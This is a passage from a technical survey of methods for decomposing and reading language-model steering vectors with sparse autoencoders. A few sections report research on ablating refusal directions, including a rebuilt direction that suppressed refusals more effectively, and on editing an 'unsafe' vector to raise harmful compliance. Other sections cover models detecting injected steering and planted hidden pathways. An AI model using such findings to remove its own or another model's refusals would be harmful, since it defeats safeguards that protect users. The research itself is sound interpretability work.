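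### Five ways to get a code

Several methods use the same dictionary but avoid encoding the steering vector by itself. They fix different problems:

| Method | Firing caused by biases | Negative components | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the vector alone | Remains | Lost, or assigned to other features | Only the vector |
| Encode an activation with and without the vector, then subtract | Cancels | Kept | Ordinary activations to add it to |
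| Average code differences over prompt pairs | Cancels | Kept | The prompts behind the vector |
| Gradient pursuit | Avoided, as it skips the encoder | Usually ruled out | A choice of how many features to use |
| Fine-tune the coefficients | Can be optimised away | Not specifically addressed | A task with a measurable loss |

One can test any of these codes by decoding it and steering with the rebuilt vector. If that vector fails to produce the behaviour, the code has left out something important. If it succeeds, the code contains enough to produce the behaviour, but the features may still be misleading, as in the three-feature example. One can also steer with the remainder, which is the original vector minus the rebuilt one. If the remainder also steers well, the code missed something relevant.

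### Encoding with and without the vector

The most direct repair is to put the steering vector back where it will be used. For an ordinary activation $x$,

$$\Delta f(x) = f(x + \alpha v) - f(x)$$

is a signed code for the change. Both terms contain the shared component, so the encoder biases have their usual effect and the artefacts cancel. With $x = (10, 3)$ and $\alpha v = (0, -2)$, the result is −2 for A and zero for everything else, which is correct.

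The decoder bias cancels too. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses this property to get steering directions in vision models. Its method amplifies an image's active features, decodes them, and subtracts the unamplified reconstruction.

Because the result depends on $x$, one should repeat the subtraction over many activations like those the vector will be added to. One should look at the spread as well as the average, since a feature that rises on some texts and falls on others would cancel out in the average. One should also use the intended steering strength $\alpha$, because features switch on and off at thresholds. If $\alpha$ is large, however, $x + \alpha v$ may itself be out-of-distribution.

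A more basic difficulty is that the vector can be small compared with the SAE's ordinary error. With $e(x)$ for the reconstruction error at $x$, decoding the signed code misses the true change by

$$\alpha v - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta f(x) = e(x + \alpha v) - e(x).$$

Suppose both errors have a squared length of 30. If they are nearly identical, they almost cancel and the decomposition is very accurate. If they are perpendicular, their difference has a squared length of 60, which is larger than that of a steering vector with a squared length of 40. A good FVU on ordinary activations is therefore not enough to show that the decomposition is accurate, and its error should also be compared with the length of $\alpha v$.

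### Averaging over prompt pairs

If the prompts that produced the vector are available, nobody has to encode a steered activation at all. The SAE can encode each positive activation $x_+$ and each negative activation $x_-$, and the average difference is

$$\overline{\Delta f} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{q \in X}\left[f(x_+) - f(x_-)\right].$$

Mayne and colleagues propose this method but leave testing it to future work. They note that it uses two reconstructions per pair, so it can have two sets of errors. Averaging over many pairs reduces random errors but doesn't recover anything the SAE consistently misses. The average may also contain far more features than any single code, since a feature that fires on one prompt in a hundred still gets a nonzero coefficient.

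In a 2024 research update from Google DeepMind, Conmy and Nanda had already tried the subtraction on single pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL. Their "wedding" vector was the difference between the activations for "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". They reconstructed both activations and subtracted the reconstructions. They then compared the rebuilt vector with the original by how often the model wrote about weddings and how much its ordinary predictions got worse. The rebuilt vector did notably worse at medium lengths and slightly better at small and large ones.

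Keeping only the positive prompt features that obviously made sense made the vector even worse. Including the top three or five features from the negative prompt improved it drastically. These features seemed interpretable, but Conmy and Nanda couldn't explain why subtracting them mattered so much. A code limited to positive coefficients would have left them out, as would a person selecting features by name.

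They had more success with an "anger" vector, made from the prompts "Anger" and "Calm". Adding a single anger feature steered better than adding the whole vector. This is useful for steering, but it doesn't explain the original vector, which evidently contained other things that made it steer worse.

#### Newer tests

Recent methods use code differences mainly to improve steering vectors, and their results are only indirect evidence about interpretation. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, encode positive and negative examples separately and pick the set $K$ of features that best distinguish them. They multiply those features by a factor $m$, decode, add back the reconstruction error and recompute the mean difference. For mean-difference vectors this works out as

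$$v' = v + (m - 1)\sum_{i \in K} \overline{\Delta f}_i\, d_i .$$

On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate rose for all six concepts they tried, with gains ranging from two percentage points for corrigibility (28% to 30%) to sixteen for political speech (20% to 36%). They used 50 prompts per concept, so two points is a single prompt, and they searched over many values of $m$, the number of features and the steering strength. In the formula, $v'$ still contains the whole original vector, so the gains suggest that the chosen features are relevant but can't show that the code alone would have been enough.

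In *Enhancing LLM Steering Through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) averaged code differences over only 50 prompt pairs for each of five behaviours in Llama 3 8B. They then had a language model judge each feature's relevance from its description, and it classified 93.6% of the features with positive differences as noise. The remaining features made up only 42.2% of the relevant features they eventually identified.

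They then subtracted the noise from the original vector and added the missing features. The success rate rose from 20% to 34% for sycophancy and from 86% to 98% for corrigibility, which gives Wang and colleagues some evidence that their sorting was mostly sensible. But they sorted features by description, and in the wedding experiment some of the features that mattered had no obvious connection to weddings. So even without any out-of-distribution input, a code averaged over a few dozen pairs can consist mostly of irrelevant features and still miss much of what matters.

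A stricter design steers with the decoded difference alone. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes this as a baseline for models that control robots and drops any task on which the SAE explains less than 80% of the variance in held-out activations. This cut-off is sensible, but for the reason given above, it should also apply to the differences.

### Gradient pursuit

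Gradient pursuit ignores the encoder and searches the dictionary for a few directions that add up to the vector. It is a form of per-sample inference. Lewis Smith, who describes a version for SAEs in the same update as Conmy and Nanda, starts with all coefficients $c_i$ at zero and repeats these steps until he reaches the desired number of features:

1. Compute what is still unexplained, $r = v - \sum_i c_i d_i$.
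2. Find the feature whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with $r$, and add it to the active set $S$.
3. For every feature in $S$, compute $g_i = d_i \cdot r$, the direction in which to adjust its coefficient.
4. With $u = \sum_{i \in S} g_i d_i$, take a step of the best possible size, $\eta = (u \cdot r)/(u \cdot u)$, so that each $c_i$ becomes $c_i + \eta g_i$.
5. Set any negative coefficient to zero.

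Given $v = (0, 2)$ from the three-feature example, the algorithm picks A in its first round and gives it a coefficient of 2. This accounts for all of $v$, so the algorithm never picks C. The algorithm uses no encoder biases, so the problem of offsetting them does not arise.

The sign problem remains. On (0, −2), the algorithm picks B with a coefficient of 2, just as the encoder did. Allowing negative coefficients doesn't solve this, because −2 of A and +2 of B then fit equally well, and the vector alone doesn't determine which to use. For this reason, Mayne and colleagues call the sign problem the more fundamental challenge. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses signed combinations of decoder directions to steer, but notes that a useful combination doesn't establish that one naturally active feature represents one meaningful concept.

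The user also chooses the number of features. Using too few omits part of the vector, and using too many starts to fit its noise. A feature that appears at only one setting deserves little weight.

### Task vectors and fine-tuned coefficients

Gradient pursuit did poorly on task vectors. Given a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model produces the opposite of "fast". Researchers make a task vector by averaging the model's activations at the arrows over many such prompts. Adding this vector to the activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

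Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, found that encoding these vectors directly gave mostly irrelevant features and noticeably weakened the vectors' effect. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* (2024), an earlier post from the same project, reports that reconstruction almost completely destroyed an English-to-Spanish vector in Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model.

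The cause can't be quite the same as for corrigibility, because a task vector is an average of activations rather than a difference between them, so it still has the shared component that the encoder biases are calibrated for. This component may also be why gradient pursuit did poorly. The method selects the largest components first, and in some cases the top 30 or so were dense features, which fire on a large share of text. A budget of 5 or 20 features could be used up before the method selected any related to the task.

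Their solution is to optimise the coefficients for the task itself. They begin with the encoder's code for the task vector, decode it, add the result to the model's activations at the arrows, and measure the model's prediction error on prompts without examples. They then adjust the coefficients $c$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(c) + \lambda \sum_i |c_i| ,$$

where the second term pushes unneeded coefficients towards zero. A run uses 24 training examples and takes about 40 seconds on Gemma 1 2B.

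Across several models and SAEs, this fine-tuning removed 50–80% of the active features while preserving, and often improving, the vector's effect. In Phi-3, it cut the number of features from about 100 to between 8 and 15. Gradient pursuit rarely improved on the original task vector and almost always did worse than fine-tuning.

There is good evidence that many of the surviving features are real. In ordinary text unrelated to the experiment, one feature from the antonym task fires on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the model has to produce the opposite. Kharlapenko and colleagues also steered with single features and found that most helped with one task or a few related ones.

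It is less clear whether the fine-tuned code describes the original task vector. Optimisation starts from that vector, but the loss doesn't include it, so the code can move away from it. In one test, the vector for translating single words into Spanish gave a prediction error of 18.1 on whole sentences, while the fine-tuned version gave 14.7. The lower error means better steering, but a faithful decomposition should have reproduced the original's weakness. *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning* rates the method's faithfulness to the original vector as low and warns of a possible interpretability illusion, in which a direction produces the right behaviour but isn't the one the model normally uses. Fine-tuning is better suited to finding features that can perform a task than to explaining why a given vector performs it.

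### Refusal, sycophancy and optimised vectors

Gradient pursuit has worked better on a refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini. Removing this single direction from the residual stream at every layer makes the model stop refusing harmful requests. Researchers used gradient pursuit to rebuild the direction from two SAE features, both related to refusal, one of which fires mainly on apologies. Removing the rebuilt direction suppressed refusals more effectively than removing the original, without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test.

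Averaging the codes of harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting one average from the other ranked the same two features highest as the search did. This agreement is more convincing than the improvement in steering because the subtraction starts from natural activations and the search starts from the finished vector, so the two methods have different weaknesses. The behavioural test was small, though, with 100 prompts and one automated judge, and the result was sensitive to the number of features.

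The sycophancy vector was harder to decompose. In Phi-3, a version rebuilt from three features steered less well than the original. When asked to agree that people should eat candy at every meal, the model would begin "Yes, I agree" and then explain that it was a bad idea. The features seemed to relate more to answering multiple-choice questions than to flattery, and the prompts used to create the vector were in multiple-choice format. In Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, the researchers found no sparse combination of features that reproduced the effect.

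Some behaviours may involve many features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared vectors for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating personas with the features of a crosscoder, an SAE variant trained on two models at once. The highest cosine similarity between any persona vector and any feature was 0.38, so that feature's direction accounts for only about 14% of the vector's squared length.

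Vectors found by gradient descent are even harder to decompose. One method searches for a vector that changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible when added at an early layer. Nobody chooses the behaviour in advance, so there are no positive and negative prompts to encode and no task loss for fine-tuning a code.

For one such vector in Phi-3, gradient pursuit on the resulting change at the later layer found features that fire on step-by-step arithmetic solutions. Steering with one of these features made the model output arithmetic problems, but steering with another had no interesting effect. In Gemma 1 2B, a reconstruction with 16 features preserved little beyond a wordy style, and a mistake in the prompt format makes even that result hard to interpret. Encoding activations with and without the vector requires neither prompt pairs nor a task. It seems the more promising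 approach here, but these experiments didn't test it.

### Starting from differences

A steering vector can also be built from known parts. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, constructs vectors as signed sums of a limited number of decoder directions, chosen to bring the features' firing rates closer to those on a target set of texts. The main experiment tried to make a model ask a particular kind of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. On Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors beat a version of the method from Zhao and colleagues for six of seven kinds of question, though the text deteriorated at high steering strengths. The coefficients are exact by construction, but they may not match the features that change in the model, because adding one direction can activate or suppress other features whose directions overlap with it.

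In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) instead train a new, small SAE on differences between activations, with 16 features and no decoder bias. They match each token's activation in a positive text with the most similar activation from a set of negative texts and take the difference. Because the new SAE is trained on these differences, its encoder biases suit them. Its codes still can't be negative, but any direction that regularly has a negative coefficient in the original dictionary can get its own feature in the new one.

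In seven of eight settings, these features steered the model towards a more consistent theme than the mean-difference vector did. Hiramatsu and colleagues found that selecting the best features by automated judgement explains part of this advantage, but in most settings it does not explain all of it.

They also used a decomposition to predict the effect of editing a vector. An "unsafe" vector, made by subtracting safe responses from unsafe ones, should make a model comply with harmful requests. In three of four settings, it did not raise compliance above the unsteered model's level. Some of the new SAEs' features corresponded to calling a request illegal or withholding details. If the vector contained those directions, they would explain the result, because they partly counteracted its intended effect.

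Removing one such direction from the vector raised the score on a benchmark of harmful compliance from 0.06 to 0.35 at the earlier layer tested in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 0.01 to 0.08 at the earlier layer in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes at the later layers were small. The prediction was correct where the effect was large enough to see, which is better evidence for an interpretation of the vector than a plausible list of names for its directions.

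However, every dataset needs its own SAE, and someone has to interpret each SAE's features from scratch. With only 16 features, the decomposition is coarse, and its parts describe how one set of texts differs from another. They don't necessarily correspond to features that the model uses on ordinary text.

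## Reading a model while it is being steered

An SAE is better suited to a steered activation than to a bare steering vector, because the activation keeps the shared component that Mayne and colleagues found missing from the vector. The main remaining difficulty is steering strength. Weak steering may leave the SAE's code nearly correct, but strong steering can turn it into a list of the encoder directions that overlap with the vector.

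### How the code changes with strength

Let $w_i$ be the encoder direction of feature $i$ and $p_i(0)$ its pre-activation on the unsteered activation $x$. Adding $\alpha v$ moves the pre-activation along a straight line:

$$p_i(\alpha) = p_i(0) + \alpha\,(w_i \cdot v) .$$

A feature that is off and has a positive dot product with $v$ starts to fire when this line reaches its threshold $\theta_i$, which is zero for a ReLU:

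$$\alpha^*_i = \frac{\theta_i - p_i(0)}{w_i \cdot v} .$$

If the feature starts at −3 with a threshold of 2 and a dot product of 0.05, it switches on at $\alpha = 5/0.05 = 100$. The same formula gives the strength at which an active feature with a negative dot product switches off.

Between two such switches, a ReLU SAE's error changes at a constant rate. If $A$ is the set of active features, each unit of $\alpha$ adds

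$$v - \sum_{i \in A} (w_i \cdot v)\, d_i$$

to the error vector. When the active features can rebuild $v$ between them, this is close to zero and the error hardly grows. Each switch changes the rate, for better or worse, so a little steering can even reduce the error. Once $\alpha$ is large enough, every feature with a positive dot product is on and every feature with a negative one is off. With $E$ for the encoder matrix, $D$ for the matrix of decoder directions and $(\cdot)_+$ for setting negative entries to zero, the error then grows as

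$$\|e(x + \alpha v)\| \approx \alpha\, \|v - D(Ev)_+\| .$$

A JumpReLU SAE has the same limit, but its error jumps whenever a feature switches on or off, because the feature's activation starts at its threshold instead of rising from zero.

As $\alpha$ grows, the FVU levels off at $\|v - D(Ev)_+\|^2 / \|v\|^2$ with variance measured around the mean of ordinary activations, but keeps growing with $\alpha^2$ if the mean of the steered activations is used instead.

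A TopK SAE fails differently, because each new feature displaces an old one. Suppose the text gives one feature a strength of 8 and $v$ doesn't overlap with it. An SAE with thresholds keeps the feature at 8 whatever $\alpha$ is, but a TopK SAE drops it as soon as $k$ other features exceed 8, even though its concept is still present in the activation. A reader might then conclude that steering had removed the concept. BatchTopK SAEs don't have this problem because they use a fixed threshold.

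### Overlaps by chance

A rough calculation shows how many unrelated features strong steering can raise. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 encoder directions that are random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, and let $v$ also have length 1. The cosine similarity between $v$ and a random direction averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.021$. About 0.2% of the directions, or about 33 features, have a similarity above 0.06, which is 2.88 standard deviations above the mean. At $\alpha = 10$, these features gain a little over half a unit each, which will rarely matter. At $\alpha = 100$, each gains more than 6 units despite being unrelated to $v$.

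The displaced feature in the TopK example would also be at risk of falling outside the top $k$. If $k$ is 60 and all the other pre-activations start at zero, about 60 of them exceed 8 at a steering strength of 143.

In the same toy dictionary, with decoder directions equal to the encoder directions, the features with positive cosines together reconstruct $v$ at about 3.6 times its length and add a perpendicular part about 1.9 times as long as $v$. As steering gets stronger, the error therefore approaches about 3.2 times the length of the steering vector, for an FVU of about 10 relative to the ordinary mean. Thresholds and negative starting values mean that the error nears this limit only at higher strengths, perhaps higher than any at which the model still writes coherent text.

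Unlike random encoders, real ones have directions that cluster around related concepts and needn't have length 1, and biases that keep most features well below threshold. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar et al., 2026) measured the clustering of decoder directions for features related to refusal. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, in a dictionary of 16,384 features, such a feature had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 with its 50 nearest neighbours and 0.39 with the nearest one, compared with about 0.06 and 0.08 for random directions. In a dictionary four times as large, the averages were 0.32 and 0.55.

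Steering with a feature's own decoder direction can therefore raise its neighbours much more than expected by chance. Decoder similarities may overestimate this effect, since an encoder direction can tilt away from its neighbours' decoder directions. But multiplying $E$ by $v$ gives every dot product exactly, before running the model.

No paper appears to measure directly how SAE error changes with steering strength. Khan and colleagues tried eight nonzero strengths, but they measured how often the model refused requests. *Beyond Interpretability* uses FVU to decide whether to steer an image model on unfamiliar images, which requires only the error before steering. Testing the effect of strength would take little compute. One would add $\alpha v$ to stored activations, encode them at each strength, and compare the error with its unsteered value and with the limit above. Until someone does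 this for common SAEs and steering vectors, no particular strength can be considered safe for reading.

### Why a feature switches on

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards formal writing, and a feature named "legal contracts" becomes active. The steering vector may contain that concept, perhaps because the formal examples included legal prose. The feature is then correct, but it only reflects what the researcher added. Or the model may have responded to the steering by preparing to write a contract. Or neither may be true, and the feature is active because the SAE decomposes an unnatural state incorrectly. For example, the steering vector may have a small accidental overlap with the feature that never mattered on ordinary text but crossed the activation threshold once multiplied by $\alpha$.

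At the layer where the vector $v$ is added, only the first and third explanations can apply. For a fixed text, the model computes $x$ before the addition, so the addition can't affect $x$. Every change in the code comes from the dot products $w_i \cdot v$, which are computed the same way whether an overlap is meaningful or accidental.

To find a response, one has to read a later layer. Because the layers of a transformer add to the residual stream, the later activation is

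$$h'_L = h_L + \alpha v + r(\alpha),$$

where $h_L$ is its unsteered value and $r(\alpha)$ is the total change in what the layers in between wrote. A later feature's pre-activation therefore rises by $\alpha\,(w_i \cdot v)$, which the residual stream has simply carried forward, plus $w_i \cdot r(\alpha)$, which the model computed. Suppose the feature starts at 2, has a threshold of 5 and reaches 12 under steering. If the carried part contributes 9 and the response 1, the feature would have fired without any response. If the contributions are 1 and 9, the model's own computation switched it on.

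The steering vector's share of this split grows as steering gets stronger. Most language models rescale the residual stream before each attention or MLP component reads it. When $\alpha$ is very large, the rescaled stream points almost entirely along $v$, so the components' outputs approach fixed values and $r(\alpha)$ stops growing, while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. Even an SAE at a later layer may then mostly reflect $\alpha v$.

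### How unnatural a steered state is

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that under practical assumptions a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation exactly. This alone is no reason to distrust an SAE on steered activations, because the set of possible prompts is countable and nearly any displacement would miss all of their activations. Held-out text also produces activations that were not in the SAE's training data, and the SAE usually reconstructs them well enough.

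On three models with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, Mishra and colleagues searched for the tokens whose natural activations were closest to the steered ones. The search usually recovered the original prompt, even when steering was strong. Steering had moved the activation away from its usual value without bringing it near another text's activation. They also tried prompts containing up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests. With 32 or more examples, the model often complied, as it does under steering, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. Activations from prompts that produce the same behaviour are therefore a poor substitute for steered activations when testing an SAE.

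*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls a departure from natural activations harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the later computation, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways that natural inputs leave unused. Both definitions concern the effect on the model, so an SAE needs a separate check. A direction that every later layer ignores can still overlap with the SAE's encoder directions and activate features.

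#### Activations built from features

One might also hope that steering with decoder directions keeps an activation natural, because the SAE can express the result. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, tested a related idea. They built synthetic activations out of SAE features, moved real layer 1 activations towards them in steps of 0.5, and recorded the step at which the final layer's activation changed fastest. The change comes earlier when the target is a real activation than when it is a random one:

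| Target of the movement | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Features with matched firing rates and similarities to the strongest feature | 43.5 |
| Features with matched firing rates only | 49.6 |
| Random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations | 52.5 |

Synthetic activations built by combining features without preserving the similarities between them behaved more like random vectors than like real activations. Preserving those similarities removed most of the difference, but a second test showed that some remained. Real activations sit on plateaus, regions where a small disturbance barely changes the output, and the plateaus were weaker even for the structured synthetic activations.

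This is only one result, on an early layer of GPT-2 small with ten-token prompts, but it is a good reason not to treat low reconstruction error as proof that a steered state is natural. An SAE can reconstruct a sum of its own decoder directions well even if no text would produce that combination.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) proposes training a generative model on activations and using it to keep steered activations close to natural ones. This might also make the steered activations easier to read with an SAE. However, the correction changes the intervention, so the reading would apply only to a model that runs on the corrected activations.

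#### The right answer through an unnatural route

A steered model that behaves as intended may be using a computation it never uses on natural text. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways for such computations in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them. They scored several warning signs by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance.

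Two standard measures of distance from natural activations, taken where the intervention occurred, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about pronouns and never above 0.62 on any task. A test on later layers did better. It forces each neuron back into its range on natural prompts with the same output, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their natural ranges, but between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when only the combination of values was unnatural.

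In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural ranges, so the problem may be rare. But the test can miss unnatural combinations of neuron values, and in Qwen 2.5 7B, about 30% of one optimised method's successful interventions relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. A response at a later layer is therefore better evidence than a feature at the steering layer, but it does not prove that the model is working normally.

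### Features that do respond

Some later features clearly reflect more than the carried vector. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread or justice, at layer 37 of 62 in Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They read later layers with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict an MLP's output from its input.

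Hundreds of thousands of later features grew steadily stronger as the steering strength increased. Some matched the steered concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the vector represented granite. Others were for emphatic interjections and informal transitions, and these grew stronger whatever the concept was. Someone who read only the feature names might therefore think that the granite vector made the model's language more informal.

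Another group of features, which the researchers call gates, promotes the answer "No". The most important gate is strongest without steering and weakens whether the vector is added or subtracted. A carried overlap can't produce this pattern, because $\alpha\,(w_i \cdot v)$ rises on one side of zero and falls on the other. Rescaling could weaken a feature on both sides, but it can't easily explain why the gate's activation roughly doubled when the researchers removed the growing features that feed into it. Removing the top gates cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%, so these features also affect what the model says about the steering.

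By contrast, removing the 200 features whose output directions most directly promoted "Yes" made no meaningful difference to the answer, even though those features were active.

#### When the model resists

A steered model can also correct itself while the steering vector is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain everyday topics while steering it towards unrelated ones. In 3.8% of 4,877 responses, the model interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. Four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time, and there were no self-corrections in 7,892 control trials without steering.

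McKenzie and colleagues found 26 SAE features associated with this behaviour. These features fired 4.4 times as strongly in off-topic passages as in baseline responses, and weakened once the correction began. Setting them to zero reduced the share of responses with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, but removing random features did not.

The features could be responding to the steering vector or to the off-topic words the model had already written. To separate the two, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer. It corrected itself in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model, so the words alone were enough to start a correction. Even without the vector, a feature can fire on the text that steering produced, which adds a fourth possible explanation whenever the model generates its own text.

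### Side effects

Steering one feature usually changes others. To measure this, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added the decoder directions of 300 features in each of four models, one at a time, and encoded a later layer with a second SAE. For a small push along $d_f$, the change in a later feature's activation $\phi_j(h)$ is approximately

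$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla_h \phi_j(h)^\top d_f .$$

Feature $j$ is most sensitive along its gradient, so a decoder direction that overlaps with many features' gradients disturbs many features. In GPT-2 small, features with close neighbours in the dictionary did cause more side effects, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best predictor of side effects was the size of a feature's direct effect on the output tokens, with a correlation of 0.46. Predictions were weakest in Gemma 2 2B.

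Duan counted any later feature that changed by more than 0.05 as a side effect, without separating the steering vector carried forward in the residual stream from the model's response to it. Some of these apparent side effects may therefore come from overlap between that vector and the second SAE's encoder directions. The main experiments used only one steering strength, $\alpha = 1$. In a small test on GPT-2, choosing features expected to steer cleanly reduced side effects at strengths of 0.5 and 1, but the advantage faded at 2. This fits with Morise, who found similar first-order estimates useful at small strengths.

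Steering can also work because of its side effects. Khan and colleagues looked for the smallest steering strength at which a feature raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. In Gemma 2 9B, features in crowded parts of the dictionary needed less steering, with a rank correlation of −0.55. The neighbours of easily steered features were also about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. Some of the effect attributed to the named feature may therefore come from its neighbours. The link between crowding and steering strength was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Qwen3 8B crowding did not predict how much steering a responsive feature needed.

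The effects also depend on the text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the model's output scores. Few features had effects in a consistent direction. The effects were especially scattered for features involved in copying a word, as one would expect, since the word to copy changes with the context. Side effects observed on one prompt are therefore a poor guide to those on another.

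### Controls for a steered reading

Several inexpensive comparisons help to separate these explanations:

| Comparison | What it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| Multiply the encoder matrix by $\alpha v$ | Features that the vector alone can switch on |
| Add random vectors of the same length | Features that react to almost any disturbance |
| Vary $\alpha$ on both sides of zero | Overlap, which gives a straight line, and responses that bend |
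| Read a later layer and subtract the carried part | Features that the model itself switched on |
| Run the generated text without steering | Features that react to the words |
| Compare steered and unsteered reconstructions | SAE error that was present before steering |

The random vectors should go in at the same layer and tokens as $v$, and the comparison needs several because each has its own accidental overlaps. Vectors with the covariance of real activations are a stricter comparison than ordinary noise, for the same reason as in tests of reconstruction error.

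*Steering Awareness* (2025) shows why a noise baseline is useful. Researchers trained a model to report when it was being steered. They then predicted how an injected vector would have changed by layer 41 and added the predicted change at that layer. The model's probability of reporting steering was 0.50, compared with 0.33 for the original vector at layer 41 and 0.31 for noise of the same length. Without the noise result, 0.33 might have looked like evidence that the model partly recognized the vector.

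A strength sweep should start well below the strength of interest and record where each feature switches on. At the steering layer, these points must match $\alpha^*_i$, so a mismatch means the code or the scaling is wrong. At later layers, a mismatch is evidence that the model is responding to the steering. Strengths are easier to compare when expressed as multiples of the typical activation length. Khan and colleagues' experiment broke down at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, apparently because the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force there as at layer 22.

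A sweep over steering strengths also has to include the model's output. McKenzie and colleagues found that self-corrections were most common slightly below their reference strength, and that stronger steering made the text repetitive. A feature that fires only once the text has broken down reflects that breakdown, which may have little to do with the behaviour the vector was meant to produce.

The last comparison in the table concerns editing through the SAE. Replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction introduces both the edit and the SAE's reconstruction error. Hoang and colleagues therefore compare each edited reconstruction with the unedited one. In their work on image models, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026, *From Activation to Intervention*) keep the original activation and add only the change in the selected feature, $(\gamma - 1)\,z_k d_k$, where $z_k$ is the feature's strength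 and $\gamma$ is the factor by which they multiply it.

Reconstruction may also lose the change that steering makes inside the model. As with a rebuilt steering vector, one can test this by running the later layers on the reconstructed steered activation and checking whether the steered behaviour persists. Gu and colleagues use a similar check for images, decoding the altered activations into a picture. Steering along the gradient of a target feature gave less stable pictures, and less consistent responses in that feature, than steering along a combination of a few SAE directions with the same total length. The gradient is guaranteed to be the direction in which the feature rises fastest only for very small steps, so a larger step along it may not raise the feature the most.

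### Active features and causal features

Even a feature that passes these controls may not cause the steered behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activation patterns on natural prompts generally can't show whether it does. Suppose every natural activation has a second coordinate of zero. Then a model that outputs $x_1$ and one that outputs $x_1 + 5x_2$ behave identically on every natural prompt, so all correlations between features and outputs are the same. But adding the vector (0, 1) to an activation leaves the first model's output unchanged and raises the second's by 5.

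In their experiments, nearly all of the typical steering vector lay outside the directions in which the observed activations varied. That was almost inevitable, because they analysed at most eleven prompts at a time, and the activations of eleven prompts can vary in at most ten directions. The proof has less force for a large corpus whose activations vary in nearly every direction, although strong steering can still produce activations that no prompt would.

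When Guo and colleagues removed single features and the output changed, the gradient of the output correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from correlations with the output were right in 17–35% of cases, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. This is probably in part because their linear probe reads only the last token, so it predicts no change for features that fire only on earlier tokens. Anyone who can steer a model can usually also compute the gradient, with one backward pass per prompt, so there is little reason to rely on correlations.

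The effect of steering a feature can't be reliably predicted from its name either. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, describe two features that both fire on "green" and promote similar words. When the model was asked the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changed the answer to "Red" and suppressing the other did nothing. The second feature feeds into later features for colour codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the hexadecimal code for green.

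Goel and colleagues then gave a language model ten groups of similar features and asked it to rank them by how likely they were to change a given answer. A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing would average 0.5. Given only the texts on which each feature fires most strongly, the model scored 0.457. Adding the later features that each one connects to improved the score to 0.381, still closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. It is safer to test the feature that matters most to a conclusion by suppressing it while the steering continues and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

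## Reading unfamiliar text, adversarial text and fine-tuned models

Someone who steers a model knows the added vector and can calculate its direct effect on every feature. With an unfamiliar input, the model computes the whole activation, so the SAE can't be checked this way. Features may fire when their concepts are absent or fail to fire when they are present.

### Misspelled stories

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, created text they could be confident was unfamiliar to the model. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2 with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no misspellings. They also trained a ReLU SAE at each layer on activations from the same stories. They put one typo in each of a chosen share of the words by swapping neighbouring letters, substituting a nearby key or changing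 capitalisation. Each token is a single character and the typos preserve length, so a misspelled story has as many tokens as the original.

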